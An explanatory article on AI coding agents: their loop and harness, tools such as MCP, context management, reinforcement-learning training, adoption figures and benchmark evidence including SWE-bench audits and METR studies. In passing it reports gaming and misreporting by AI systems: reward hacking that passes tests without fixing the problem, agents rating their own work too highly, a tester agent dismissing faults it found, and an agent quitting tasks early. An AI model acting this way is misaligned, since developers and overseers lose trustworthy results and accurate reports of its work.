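# AI coding agents: how they work, and the evidence on their productivity and reliability

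## From code completion to agents that carry out software tasks

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task described in ordinary language. It reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs commands and tests, and returns the result. The best-known products are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Copilot from GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft. Earlier AI tools for programmers only suggested the rest of a line as somebody typed. Agents arrived in early 2025 and within about a year were in common use among professional developers.

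### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a shopping app promises 10% off orders of $100 or more, but a customer notices that an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. The code checks whether the total is "greater than" $100 when it should check whether it is "greater than or equal to" $100. The fix adds a single character, but making it involves a good deal of other routine work.

The work starts with an issue, an entry in the project's task list where developers describe the fault and agree on what the app should do. One of them takes it on. The app's code is in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. The developer opens a branch, a line of work kept separate from what colleagues are doing, and looks for the faulty comparison. Finding it may take an hour, though correcting it takes only a few seconds. The repository also contains a test suite,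 a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. The developer adds a test for an order of exactly $100, sees it fail on the old code and pass on the new, and runs the rest of the suite to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. Then the developer saves the change with a short description as a commit, a recorded set of changes that anyone can later reverse.

The next step is a pull request, a proposed set of changes submitted for review. In code review, another developer reads the change and may send it back, for example to ask whether the free-delivery rule contains the same mistake. Once the reviewer is satisfied, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the change to the main code that the whole team builds on. Customers don't get the fix until the next release, a numbered version of the app that the team makes available to users.

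Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat this sequence as a production line. Each stage combines the output of the one before: lines of code make up files, a commit bundles changes to several files, a pull request combines commits, and so on through the whole project to the release. Each stage also needs its own review, coordination or design work. The comparison is useful because AI tools have been introduced at different stages.

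### Three generations of tools

All of these tools run on a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a huge amount of text, including a great deal of source code, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because code is also text, the model can complete a line of code or write a whole file in the same way. Further training rewards output that follows instructions or solves a problem, such as code that passes its tests. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. In an agent, ordinary software carries out these actions when the model's output calls for them, then returns the results to the model.

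Autocomplete came first. GitHub launched Copilot, an add-on for code editors, in June 2022. In the discount example, the developer would still have to find the faulty comparison, but when they started typing the new test, Copilot would suggest the rest, which they could accept or ignore. Chatbots followed after ChatGPT appeared that November. Developers asked them to explain errors or draft fragments of code, and typically copied the answers into their editor by hand.

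**Interactive agents** date from early 2025, when several of these products became able to act on the code themselves. A developer using Claude Code on their own machine can report that orders of exactly $100 get no discount and ask for a fix with a test. The agent searches the repository, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The developer watches, answers questions, approves the edits and remains responsible for adding them to the project. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" agents because the person and the agent work at the same time.

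**Autonomous agents** ("async" in the same paper) work without the developer watching. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced a version of Copilot that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. When it finishes, it notifies the developer, who merges the pull request, asks for revisions or rejects it. This leaves the developer to describe the task beforehand and judge the result afterwards.

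The table follows the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, slightly simplified.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Person writes, faster | Agent writes, person approves | Agent |
| Editing several files | Person | Agent edits, person approves | Agent |
| Commits | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Pull request | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent opens it, person reviews |
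| Release | Person | Person | Person |

The two kinds of agent differ more in how developers use them than in the product itself. Demirer and colleagues note that developers can use Codex and Claude Code in either mode, going back and forth with the agent over small steps or assigning it a larger task and waiting for the pull request. The products have since made switching easier. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, described a Copilot feature that lets a single session on a remote computer move between GitHub's app, the code editor, the command line and the web. The product's name is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone supervised the work, since a developer using Claude Code may read every edit or leave ten tasks running overnight.

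### How many developers use agents

The broadest survey is by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including its own coding agent. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. Ninety per cent used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code had the largest share, at 39% of developers, up from 18% in January, followed by Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%. JetBrains weighted the answers to correct for region, familiarity with its own products and other factors, but people who answer a long survey about developer tools may still be keener on new ones than their colleagues. Use "at least once a week" can also range from one small request to a full working day.

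GitHub can directly observe the work done on its site. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the main figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on that activity. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in half a year, so agents' drafts mostly added to what people were already submitting rather than replacing it.

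An outside count is somewhat lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a running tally of public GitHub activity, put the share at 32.5% of sampled pull requests up to 27 September. The gap could be because Amplifying covers only public repositories, while GitHub's activity totals generally include private ones, or because Amplifying can identify an agent's pull request only if it carries the agent's mark.

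Coding agents are much more commonly used in new projects than in old ones. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that agents leave: configuration files, commits that list an agent as an author, and pull requests opened by an agent. They found them in 72% of 12,794 projects started after August 2025, and in 26% of about 128,000 older ones. Both figures are probably too low, since a developer can use an agent without leaving a trace. But a great many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and their developers are very likely to use one themselves, so the 72% should not be assumed to hold for software such as a bank's twenty-year-old payment system.

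User counts are the least informative of these figures because people also use the products for work other than programming. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June, about a fifth of them office workers who mostly wanted reports, spreadsheets and similar documents. By October the figure in circulation was over 40 million, which appears in *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That figure combines Codex with ChatGPT for Work, so it doesn't show how many people were writing software.

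### Why the share of code written by AI does not measure productivity

Companies often express their progress with AI as a percentage of code. According to Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Microsoft attributes close to 30% of its codebase to AI, Google attributes 75% of its new code to AI, and Meta was aiming for agents to handle half of its development by late 2026. Before today's agents appeared, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (self-contained blocks of code in the Python programming language) in the United States. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits.

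These percentages do not measure the same thing. A codebase contains decades of old work, so 30% of all of it would be a far larger change than 30% of what a company wrote this year. Even with an agreed definition, the share of code written by AI would not measure time saved. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code and the rest finding faults, discussing requirements and reviewing colleagues' work. AI now writes 75% of the code. If that code needs no attention at all, the developer saves 7.5 hours, or 19% of the week. If describing the tasks and checking the results takes 5 hours, the saving falls to 2.5 hours, or about 6%. If it takes 8 hours, the developer loses half an hour. An agent that also tracks down faults might save far more than 7.5 hours, but the share of code written by AI would still be 75%.

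The share also rises when an agent writes more code than the job needs. One agent might repair the discount by changing one character, while another rewrites forty lines around it. Customers get the same fix, but the second agent adds forty times as much to the AI total and leaves a reviewer forty lines to read. Robbes and colleagues' earlier survey of GitHub, *Agentic Much?* (2026), found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than commits by people alone, though part of the difference may come from the kind of work people give to agents.

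Counting commits or pull requests instead does not solve the problem. GitHub's engineers recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before, but the public probably did not receive five times as much useful software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of tools wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code but put out 30% more releases. Xia and Miller class lines written, pull requests merged and the AI share as weak proxies for the quality of what ships. The sellers of these tools have begun to make a similar point. "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," said Jay Parikh, the Microsoft executive in charge of its AI tools for developers, in remarks that EconoTimes published alongside GitHub's record totals.

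### Five questions that public debate runs together

An argument about whether coding agents "work" is usually an argument about one of the following, and the evidence for one seldom settles another.

1. *Can the agent do the task?* Researchers test this by setting agents problems for which they already have a way of checking the answer. A good score is evidence about problems of that type.
2. *Is this particular result right?* The discount fix may pass its new test and still go wrong for a customer who pays in yen. Somebody has to examine the change itself, however well the agent scores in general.
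3. *Is the person faster?* That takes a comparison of the same kind of work with and without an agent, and the clock has to include the time spent explaining, waiting, reading and correcting.
4. *Does more software ship?* If the developer finishes the fix by ten in the morning and it then waits a week for a reviewer, customers have gained very little.
5. *Is it worth the cost?* The bill includes the fees for the agent, the hours people spend on its output and any repairs later on. Against that stands the value of the software, which is often the hardest of these to put a number on.

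Whether an agent saves time on a task and whether it benefits the firm are separate questions. An agent might take three hours to fix a bug that a good developer would fix in one, and still be worth paying for if it works through the night on bugs that nobody would otherwise fix. An agent might also save each developer an hour a day without bringing any release forward, if every change has to wait for the same two reviewers.

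## How a coding agent works: the model, its loop and its tools

The harness is the ordinary software around an agent's language model. It runs the commands the model generates, keeps the history of the work, and enforces permissions. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that normally run their makers' own models. The model and the harness work together in a loop that takes about a dozen lines to write out.

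### The loop

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text it sends to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists the contents of OpenAI's prompt: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules on which files the agent may change, any project instructions from the user, the working folder and, last, the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. After a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.

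```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + task

repeat:
    response = model(history)
    add response to history
    if response contains no tool call:
        show response to the user and stop
    for each tool call in response:
        result = run the tool call, if permissions allow it
        add result to history
    if steps, time or spending exceed the limit:
        stop
```

A tool call is text in an agreed format. The description of Codex's shell tool, for example, lists a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit, and the model supplies the values. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes every tool as taking a name and an input and returning a string of text. If a command crashes, the harness returns the error message as the result, and the model can try something else in its next response.

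The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time, including the contents of a file the agent opened twenty steps ago. The harness also can't determine whether the work is correct. It normally ends the loop when the model produces a message without a tool call, whether that message reports a working fix, reports one that doesn't work or asks a question.

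### One bug fix, call by call

An agent might repair the shopping app's discount as follows. The token counts are invented but plausible for a small project. "Tokens added" includes both the model's output and the result.

| Call | Model's output | Result | Tokens sent | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the repository for "discount" | 14 matches in five files | 12,000 | 700 |
| 2 | Read the pricing file | The file, which contains `total > 100` | 12,700 | 2,500 |
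| 3 | Read the existing discount tests | The file | 15,200 | 3,000 |
| 4 | Add a test for an order of exactly $100 | Edit made | 18,200 | 400 |
| 5 | Run the new test | Fails: expected $90, got $100 | 18,600 | 600 |
| 6 | Replace `total > 100` with `total >= 100` | Error: this text occurs twice in the file | 19,200 | 200 |
| 7 | Repeat the edit, quoting the line above it too | Edit made | 19,400 | 300 |
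| 8 | Run the whole test suite | All 412 tests pass | 19,700 | 1,300 |
| 9 | Message describing the fix | None | 21,000 | 200 |

The error at call 6 happens to be informative, because the second occurrence of the text is the free-delivery rule, which may have the same fault. A good closing message would mention it. The order of the steps is typical. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-agent* that in successful runs their agent started by reproducing the fault or searching for its source, and from about the fifth step mostly alternated between editing the code and running it.

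The conversation ends at about 21,000 tokens, but the nine calls together send 156,000, because each call resends everything before it. If the first prompt has *B* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *n* calls send *nB* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2. With 12,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, 100 calls send about 6 million tokens and 200 calls send about 22 million. Some real runs are this long. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an average of 27.2 million tokens per run on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of very long jobs.

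Caching prevents most of the repeated computation. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the provider can reuse its earlier work and process only the new text. Harness developers therefore work to keep the earlier text unchanged. When a user changes folder mid-conversation, for example, Codex adds a message about the change instead of editing the old text. Bolin also describes an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse.

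### What each tool contributes

Search lets an agent work on a project that is too large to read in full. A common alternative is to index the material in advance and pick out passages that look relevant. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Claude Code mostly searches file names and contents as it goes, which is slower but avoids relying on an outdated index. Names alone can be informative, since a file in a "tests" folder probably has a different purpose from a file of the same name in the main code.

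Once the agent has found the right place, it uses a reading tool to view all or part of the file and an editing tool to replace one passage with another. Without an editing tool, the model might have to reproduce an entire 2,000-line file to change one character, and it could introduce an error on any line.

The most general tool is the shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer. It can start any installed program, including the project's test suite, and some harnesses provide no other tool. Running the code gives the agent information that it can't reliably get by reading it. At call 5 in the example, before the agent changed the pricing code, the failing test confirmed that it had reproduced the customer's problem.

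Tests often miss faults that are obvious on screen, so an agent needs a browser to find them. In an experiment on building whole applications, an engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent to build a program for designing simple video games. The result looked reasonable, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. In a second version of the experiment, another agent clicked through the running application as a user would and reported what failed. This time the games were playable, though a badly placed wall left the engineer stuck in one.

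Agents also use version control, usually Git, which records the history of the repository. With it, they can see which lines have changed, restore the last working version after a failed attempt, and find the commit that introduced a puzzling line.

### Connecting other tools: the Model Context Protocol

Much of what a developer needs is outside the repository, in bug trackers, error logs, design programs and databases. Connecting ten agents to fifty such services would take 500 purpose-built connections. With a common standard, each agent and each service needs to implement the standard only once, for a total of 60 implementations. The best-known standard of this kind is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that two engineers started work on it in the summer of 2024. Anthropic released it that November and handed it over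 in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

A service's owner connects it by running an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and runs them on request. The harness adds this list to the other tool descriptions in the prompt. When the model's output calls for one of these tools, the harness forwards the request to the server and adds the answer to the history. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July version, gives an example request that names the action (call a tool), the tool ("search") and the input ("otters"). Since July, each request has contained everything needed to answer it, so a busy service can spread requests over many computers.

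Use of MCP is growing very fast. Developers' systems downloaded its software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with a little over 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so there are fewer users than downloads. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) put tool calls from ChatGPT users in August at 98 times their January level, though that multiple depends heavily on how low the January level was.

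Each extra tool's description takes up space in every prompt, and Anthropic warns that large, overlapping sets of tools make it unclear which one to use. Extra tools may also fall outside the harness's own protections. For instance, Codex restricts what its shell tool can do but leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

### How much the harness matters

Yang and colleagues at Princeton were the first to show clearly that tool design could change how many tasks an agent solved. They suspected that tools made for people were a poor fit for language models. A person can skim a long list of search results, but a model has to process every line, which takes computation and may distract it from the task. Their harness, SWE-agent, returned at most 50 search results, displayed files 100 lines at a time and rejected any edit that broke the code's syntax. They tested it with GPT-4 Turbo on 300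 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which a solution has to pass the project's tests. They then changed one part of the design at a time and kept the model the same.

| Version of the harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
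| Files shown 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole files shown at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |

Surprisingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that showed matches one by one, much as a text editor does for a person, than with no search tool. It tended to go through every match and use up its budget. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because three percentage points is only nine tasks out of 300. The 21-task gap between the complete harness and the plain shell is harder to attribute to chance.

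Harness design has much less effect on success with current models, at least on this kind of task. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three current harnesses. Two of these, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long instructions and separate tools for searching, reading and editing. The third, mini-SWE-agent, provides only a shell. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had mostly not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

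The shell-only agent that Yang and colleagues used as a weak baseline in 2024 now has a successor, mini-SWE-agent, that keeps up with the full products, most likely because models have become far better at using an ordinary shell and recovering from their own mistakes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. SWE-bench uses this minimal harness for one of its rankings because the scores then mostly reflect the model. The makers of full products have been simplifying too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its own coding tests.

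Some pairs of model and harness are exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A company that has chosen the best harness for one model should therefore test again when it changes models, and run each combination more than once. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks, also found that different harnesses reached similar best scores, though the consistency of their runs differed somewhat.

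The harness can still make a large difference to cost. Liu and Han found that, on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. The differences came from the length of the standing instructions, the amount of history kept and the number of steps taken. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found a fortyfold gap in tokens per solved task among three harnesses, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. They linked the extra tokens to steps in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command.

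### Working within a limited context window

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Current windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, but files, test output and failed attempts can fill even these during a long task. Filling the window also tends to make the model less accurate. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in how reliably models recall information as the text gets longer. One reason is that a model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of relationships.

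The simplest remedy is to shorten old tool results. Lewis (2026) tested mechanical rules for this in *Same Model, Different Harness*. Once the prompt filled half the context window, the harness kept the four newest results whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end, which shortened one output from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness also detected repeated failures and prompted the agent to try something else. Together, these changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 with a very small window of 20,480 tokens, but made almost no difference with a window of 262,144. Switching products is unlikely to bring a gain as large as the first, because the unmodified harness ended a run when the window was full, which most current products avoid.

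Most full harnesses use compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the conversation and the harness replaces the old history with it. Codex does this automatically when the conversation passes a set length. Claude Code's summaries are meant to preserve design decisions and unsolved bugs, and the harness also restores the five files that the agent used most recently. A summary may still leave out something that matters fifty steps later. For example, if the discount agent's summary omitted the free-delivery rule, the agent might never mention the rule to anyone. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a complete log outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve details missing from the summary.

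**Notes in files** also carry information forward. An agent can write its plan and progress in the repository and read them later, even in a new session. A talk at AI Engineer Europe 2026 described a set-up for building large applications in which a first agent turns the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. That agent also creates a progress file and a script that starts the application. Later agents can use these files to continue the work.

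Starting afresh this way was once essential for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its own estimate of its context window's limit, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the window and gave a new agent a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so they removed the resets.

**Subagents** divide the reading among several context windows. The main agent gives a subagent a limited task, such as finding every place where the app calculates a price. The subagent runs its own loop, perhaps using tens of thousands of tokens, and returns a summary, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The main agent gets the answer without the subagent's searches and dead ends, and several subagents can work at once.

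Harnesses can also give agents different roles. In the game-making experiment, one agent planned the application, one wrote it and a third tested it. The separate tester was useful because agents tended to rate their own work highly, though it needed several rounds of adjustment before it stopped dismissing faults it had found. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. With a later model, the engineer found that the tester was unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone, but that it still caught faults in harder ones.

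Adding agents can make the work worse. Bhati cites CooperBench, a set of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks, on which two cooperating agents were about 30% less successful than one agent doing both jobs. The cooperating agents communicated poorly, departed from what they had agreed and made wrong assumptions about what the other was doing. A subagent that only looks something up and reports back avoids many of these problems because it has no edits to keep consistent with another agent's.

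### Training on tasks that tests can score

A model trained only to predict text can write code but may be poor at carrying out a long series of actions. Developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning, which means letting the model attempt tasks and adjusting it according to the results. This method suits software well because a computer can often score the results automatically.

A typical training task might be an old bug together with the tests that the real fix had to pass. The model works on it in an isolated copy of the project, through the same kind of loop that users see. When it finishes, a program runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the outputs in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps. If attempts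 that include running the tests and rereading the error message succeed more often, the model will learn to do those things more often.

One common version compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

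The method gives the whole attempt one score, so a pointless detour in a successful run gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. The score also leaves out anything the tests don't measure, such as whether a colleague could understand the code. It can even reward a model for passing the tests without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

A model can also become too dependent on the harness in its training examples. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records of runs in one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. Scores for models without that training varied far less. This is a reason for caution in judging a model by its results in an unfamiliar harness, although the general-purpose models in Liu and Han's own comparison mostly adapted well.

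### How errors accumulate

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right, steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Without repairs, the model would have to make a tenth as many errors to achieve the same improvement. Error messages and tests are so valuable to an agent because they help it find errors it can repair.

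Treating steps as independent is crude, however, because an agent that has misunderstood the code will probably get the next step wrong too. In the SWE-agent experiments, an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed ones averaged 21. Current models recover much better than GPT-4 Turbo did in those experiments, but an agent that keeps failing at the same thing may still need help more than extra time.

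Tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make the simple calculation too pessimistic. If every step succeeds on half of all tasks and each step has a 98% chance of success on the other half, the average is still 99% per step. But on 100-step tasks, the agent completes all of the easy half and about 13% of the hard half, which is about 57% overall instead of 37%.

The repair rate also depends on the kind of error. A syntax checker catches a missing bracket immediately, and a good test catches a wrong total. But if the agent misinterprets the customer's request, it may write a test that repeats the mistake, and the faulty code will pass. When Yang and colleagues had a language model sort SWE-agent's failures by cause, about half were solutions that didn't fix the issue or fixed too narrow a version of it. Another 23% were runs of failed edits.

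## Deciding which work to give an agent: what test scores show

AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model. A developer deciding whether to give an agent a particular task needs to know what kinds of tasks the benchmark contains and what counts as a pass, because both usually differ from ordinary work.

### How SWE-bench turns old repairs into test tasks

SWE-bench consists of problems that people have already solved, each taken from a pull request that fixed a reported issue in a popular open-source Python project and added tests for the fix. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix, but not the human solution or the new tests. When the agent finishes, a program runs the new tests along with older tests that the change shouldn't affect, and the agent's code must pass them all.

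The discount bug would make a typical task. The agent would get the customer's report and the shopping app's code from the day before the repair, and the hidden tests would include an order of exactly $100. Any fix that passed the tests would count, even if it differed completely from the original developer's. Grading is automatic, so researchers can test every new model on hundreds of such tasks.

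The method has two weaknesses. Developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject other valid fixes. The solutions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training, which researchers call contamination. For a later version, SWE-bench Verified, people screened the 500 tasks for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI later found that this version still had serious design faults and contamination, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks are longer and come from feature changes in both public and private projects.

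### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Leading models' scores on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks also rose, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited the tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Codex agents with access to the project's code investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task.

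The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks had four main kinds of fault, illustrated below with invented examples from the shopping app.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The hidden test calls a function named `apply_discount`, the name the original developer chose. An agent that correctly repairs the existing function under its old name fails. |
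| Underspecified prompt | The tests expect the app to leave gift cards out of the total, but the issue doesn't mention gift cards. |
| Low-coverage test | The issue asks for repairs to both the discount and the free-delivery rule. The tests try only the discount, so half a repair passes. |
| Misleading prompt | The issue asks for a discount on orders "over $100", but the tests require one at exactly $100. |

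Low-coverage tests let unfinished work pass, while the other faults mostly make good work fail. A score can therefore be too high or too low, and adding or subtracting 30% won't correct it. The two reviews differed most over low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%.

The broken tasks can explain at most about 30 points of the 57-point rise, even if models went from failing all of them to passing all of them. The rest must have come from tasks that the reviewers did not find broken. But if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must also be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, or by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the published solution. At this level, a lead of two or three points is very weak evidence that one model is better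 at programming than another.

### Would the project's maintainers accept the work?

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes go into the code, and they judge changes on more than whether they pass tests. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

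Most of the pull requests had passed the hidden tests. METR included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that this had happened for only one of the 27 issues those pull requests addressed. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. The maintainers reviewed each change much as they normally would, but without the project's automatic checks and without objecting to missing tests.

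Maintainers can also disagree with one another or with their own past decisions. METR therefore gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose work was accepted as often as the human changes would score 100%.

METR's figures imply that, on average, the models' changes passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged them on about 23%, a gap of 35 percentage points. The adjustment divides 23 by 0.68, which gives 34% and narrows the gap to 24 points. METR says roughly half of the passing changes are unfit to merge even after the adjustment, though these averages imply a share nearer two-fifths.

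The reasons for rejection varied in seriousness. Some changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others passed the tests but broke something elsewhere or failed to fix the issue at all. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many failures shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone, which is much easier to fix.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt and never saw the reviewers' comments, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents could not meet the maintainers' standards, and suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The study also used a single harness and small tasks, for which the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would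 have raised the 68% baseline and made the agents look worse.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap should not be applied to today's agents. It is also unclear whether the gap was widening or narrowing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The study still gives good reason to treat a benchmark score as the share of tasks on which an agent produces a promising first draft.

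### Time horizons: measuring tasks by how long people need

A percentage also depends on how hard the benchmark is, so it is hard to compare a model from 2020 with one from 2026. METR's best-known measure is meant to solve this by expressing ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent is typically several times faster than the person when it succeeds.

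The version of the suite that METR used until this autumn had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest up to 30 hours. METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks and averaged their successful times, using experts' estimates for the 29% of tasks without a usable timing. It then ran each agent on each task several times and fitted a curve to the results:

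```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))
```

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so *β* times the difference between the logarithms of *h* and *t* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

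Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the slope is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task length has to be halved 2.3 times, which makes the task about a fifth as long. The 80% horizon is therefore about 8 hours.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 80 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 92% |
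| 12 minutes | 99% |

The 80% horizon is short because the curve is shallow. Agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent. If the slope were 3, the 80% horizon would be 29 hours. The last row is unreliable because an agent's rare failures are very hard to measure. One of the method's authors estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

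An agent with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models: in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An agent that has failed a task will therefore often fail it again. A team that learns which kinds of task its agent handles well can get a success rate much higher than the average by giving it those tasks.

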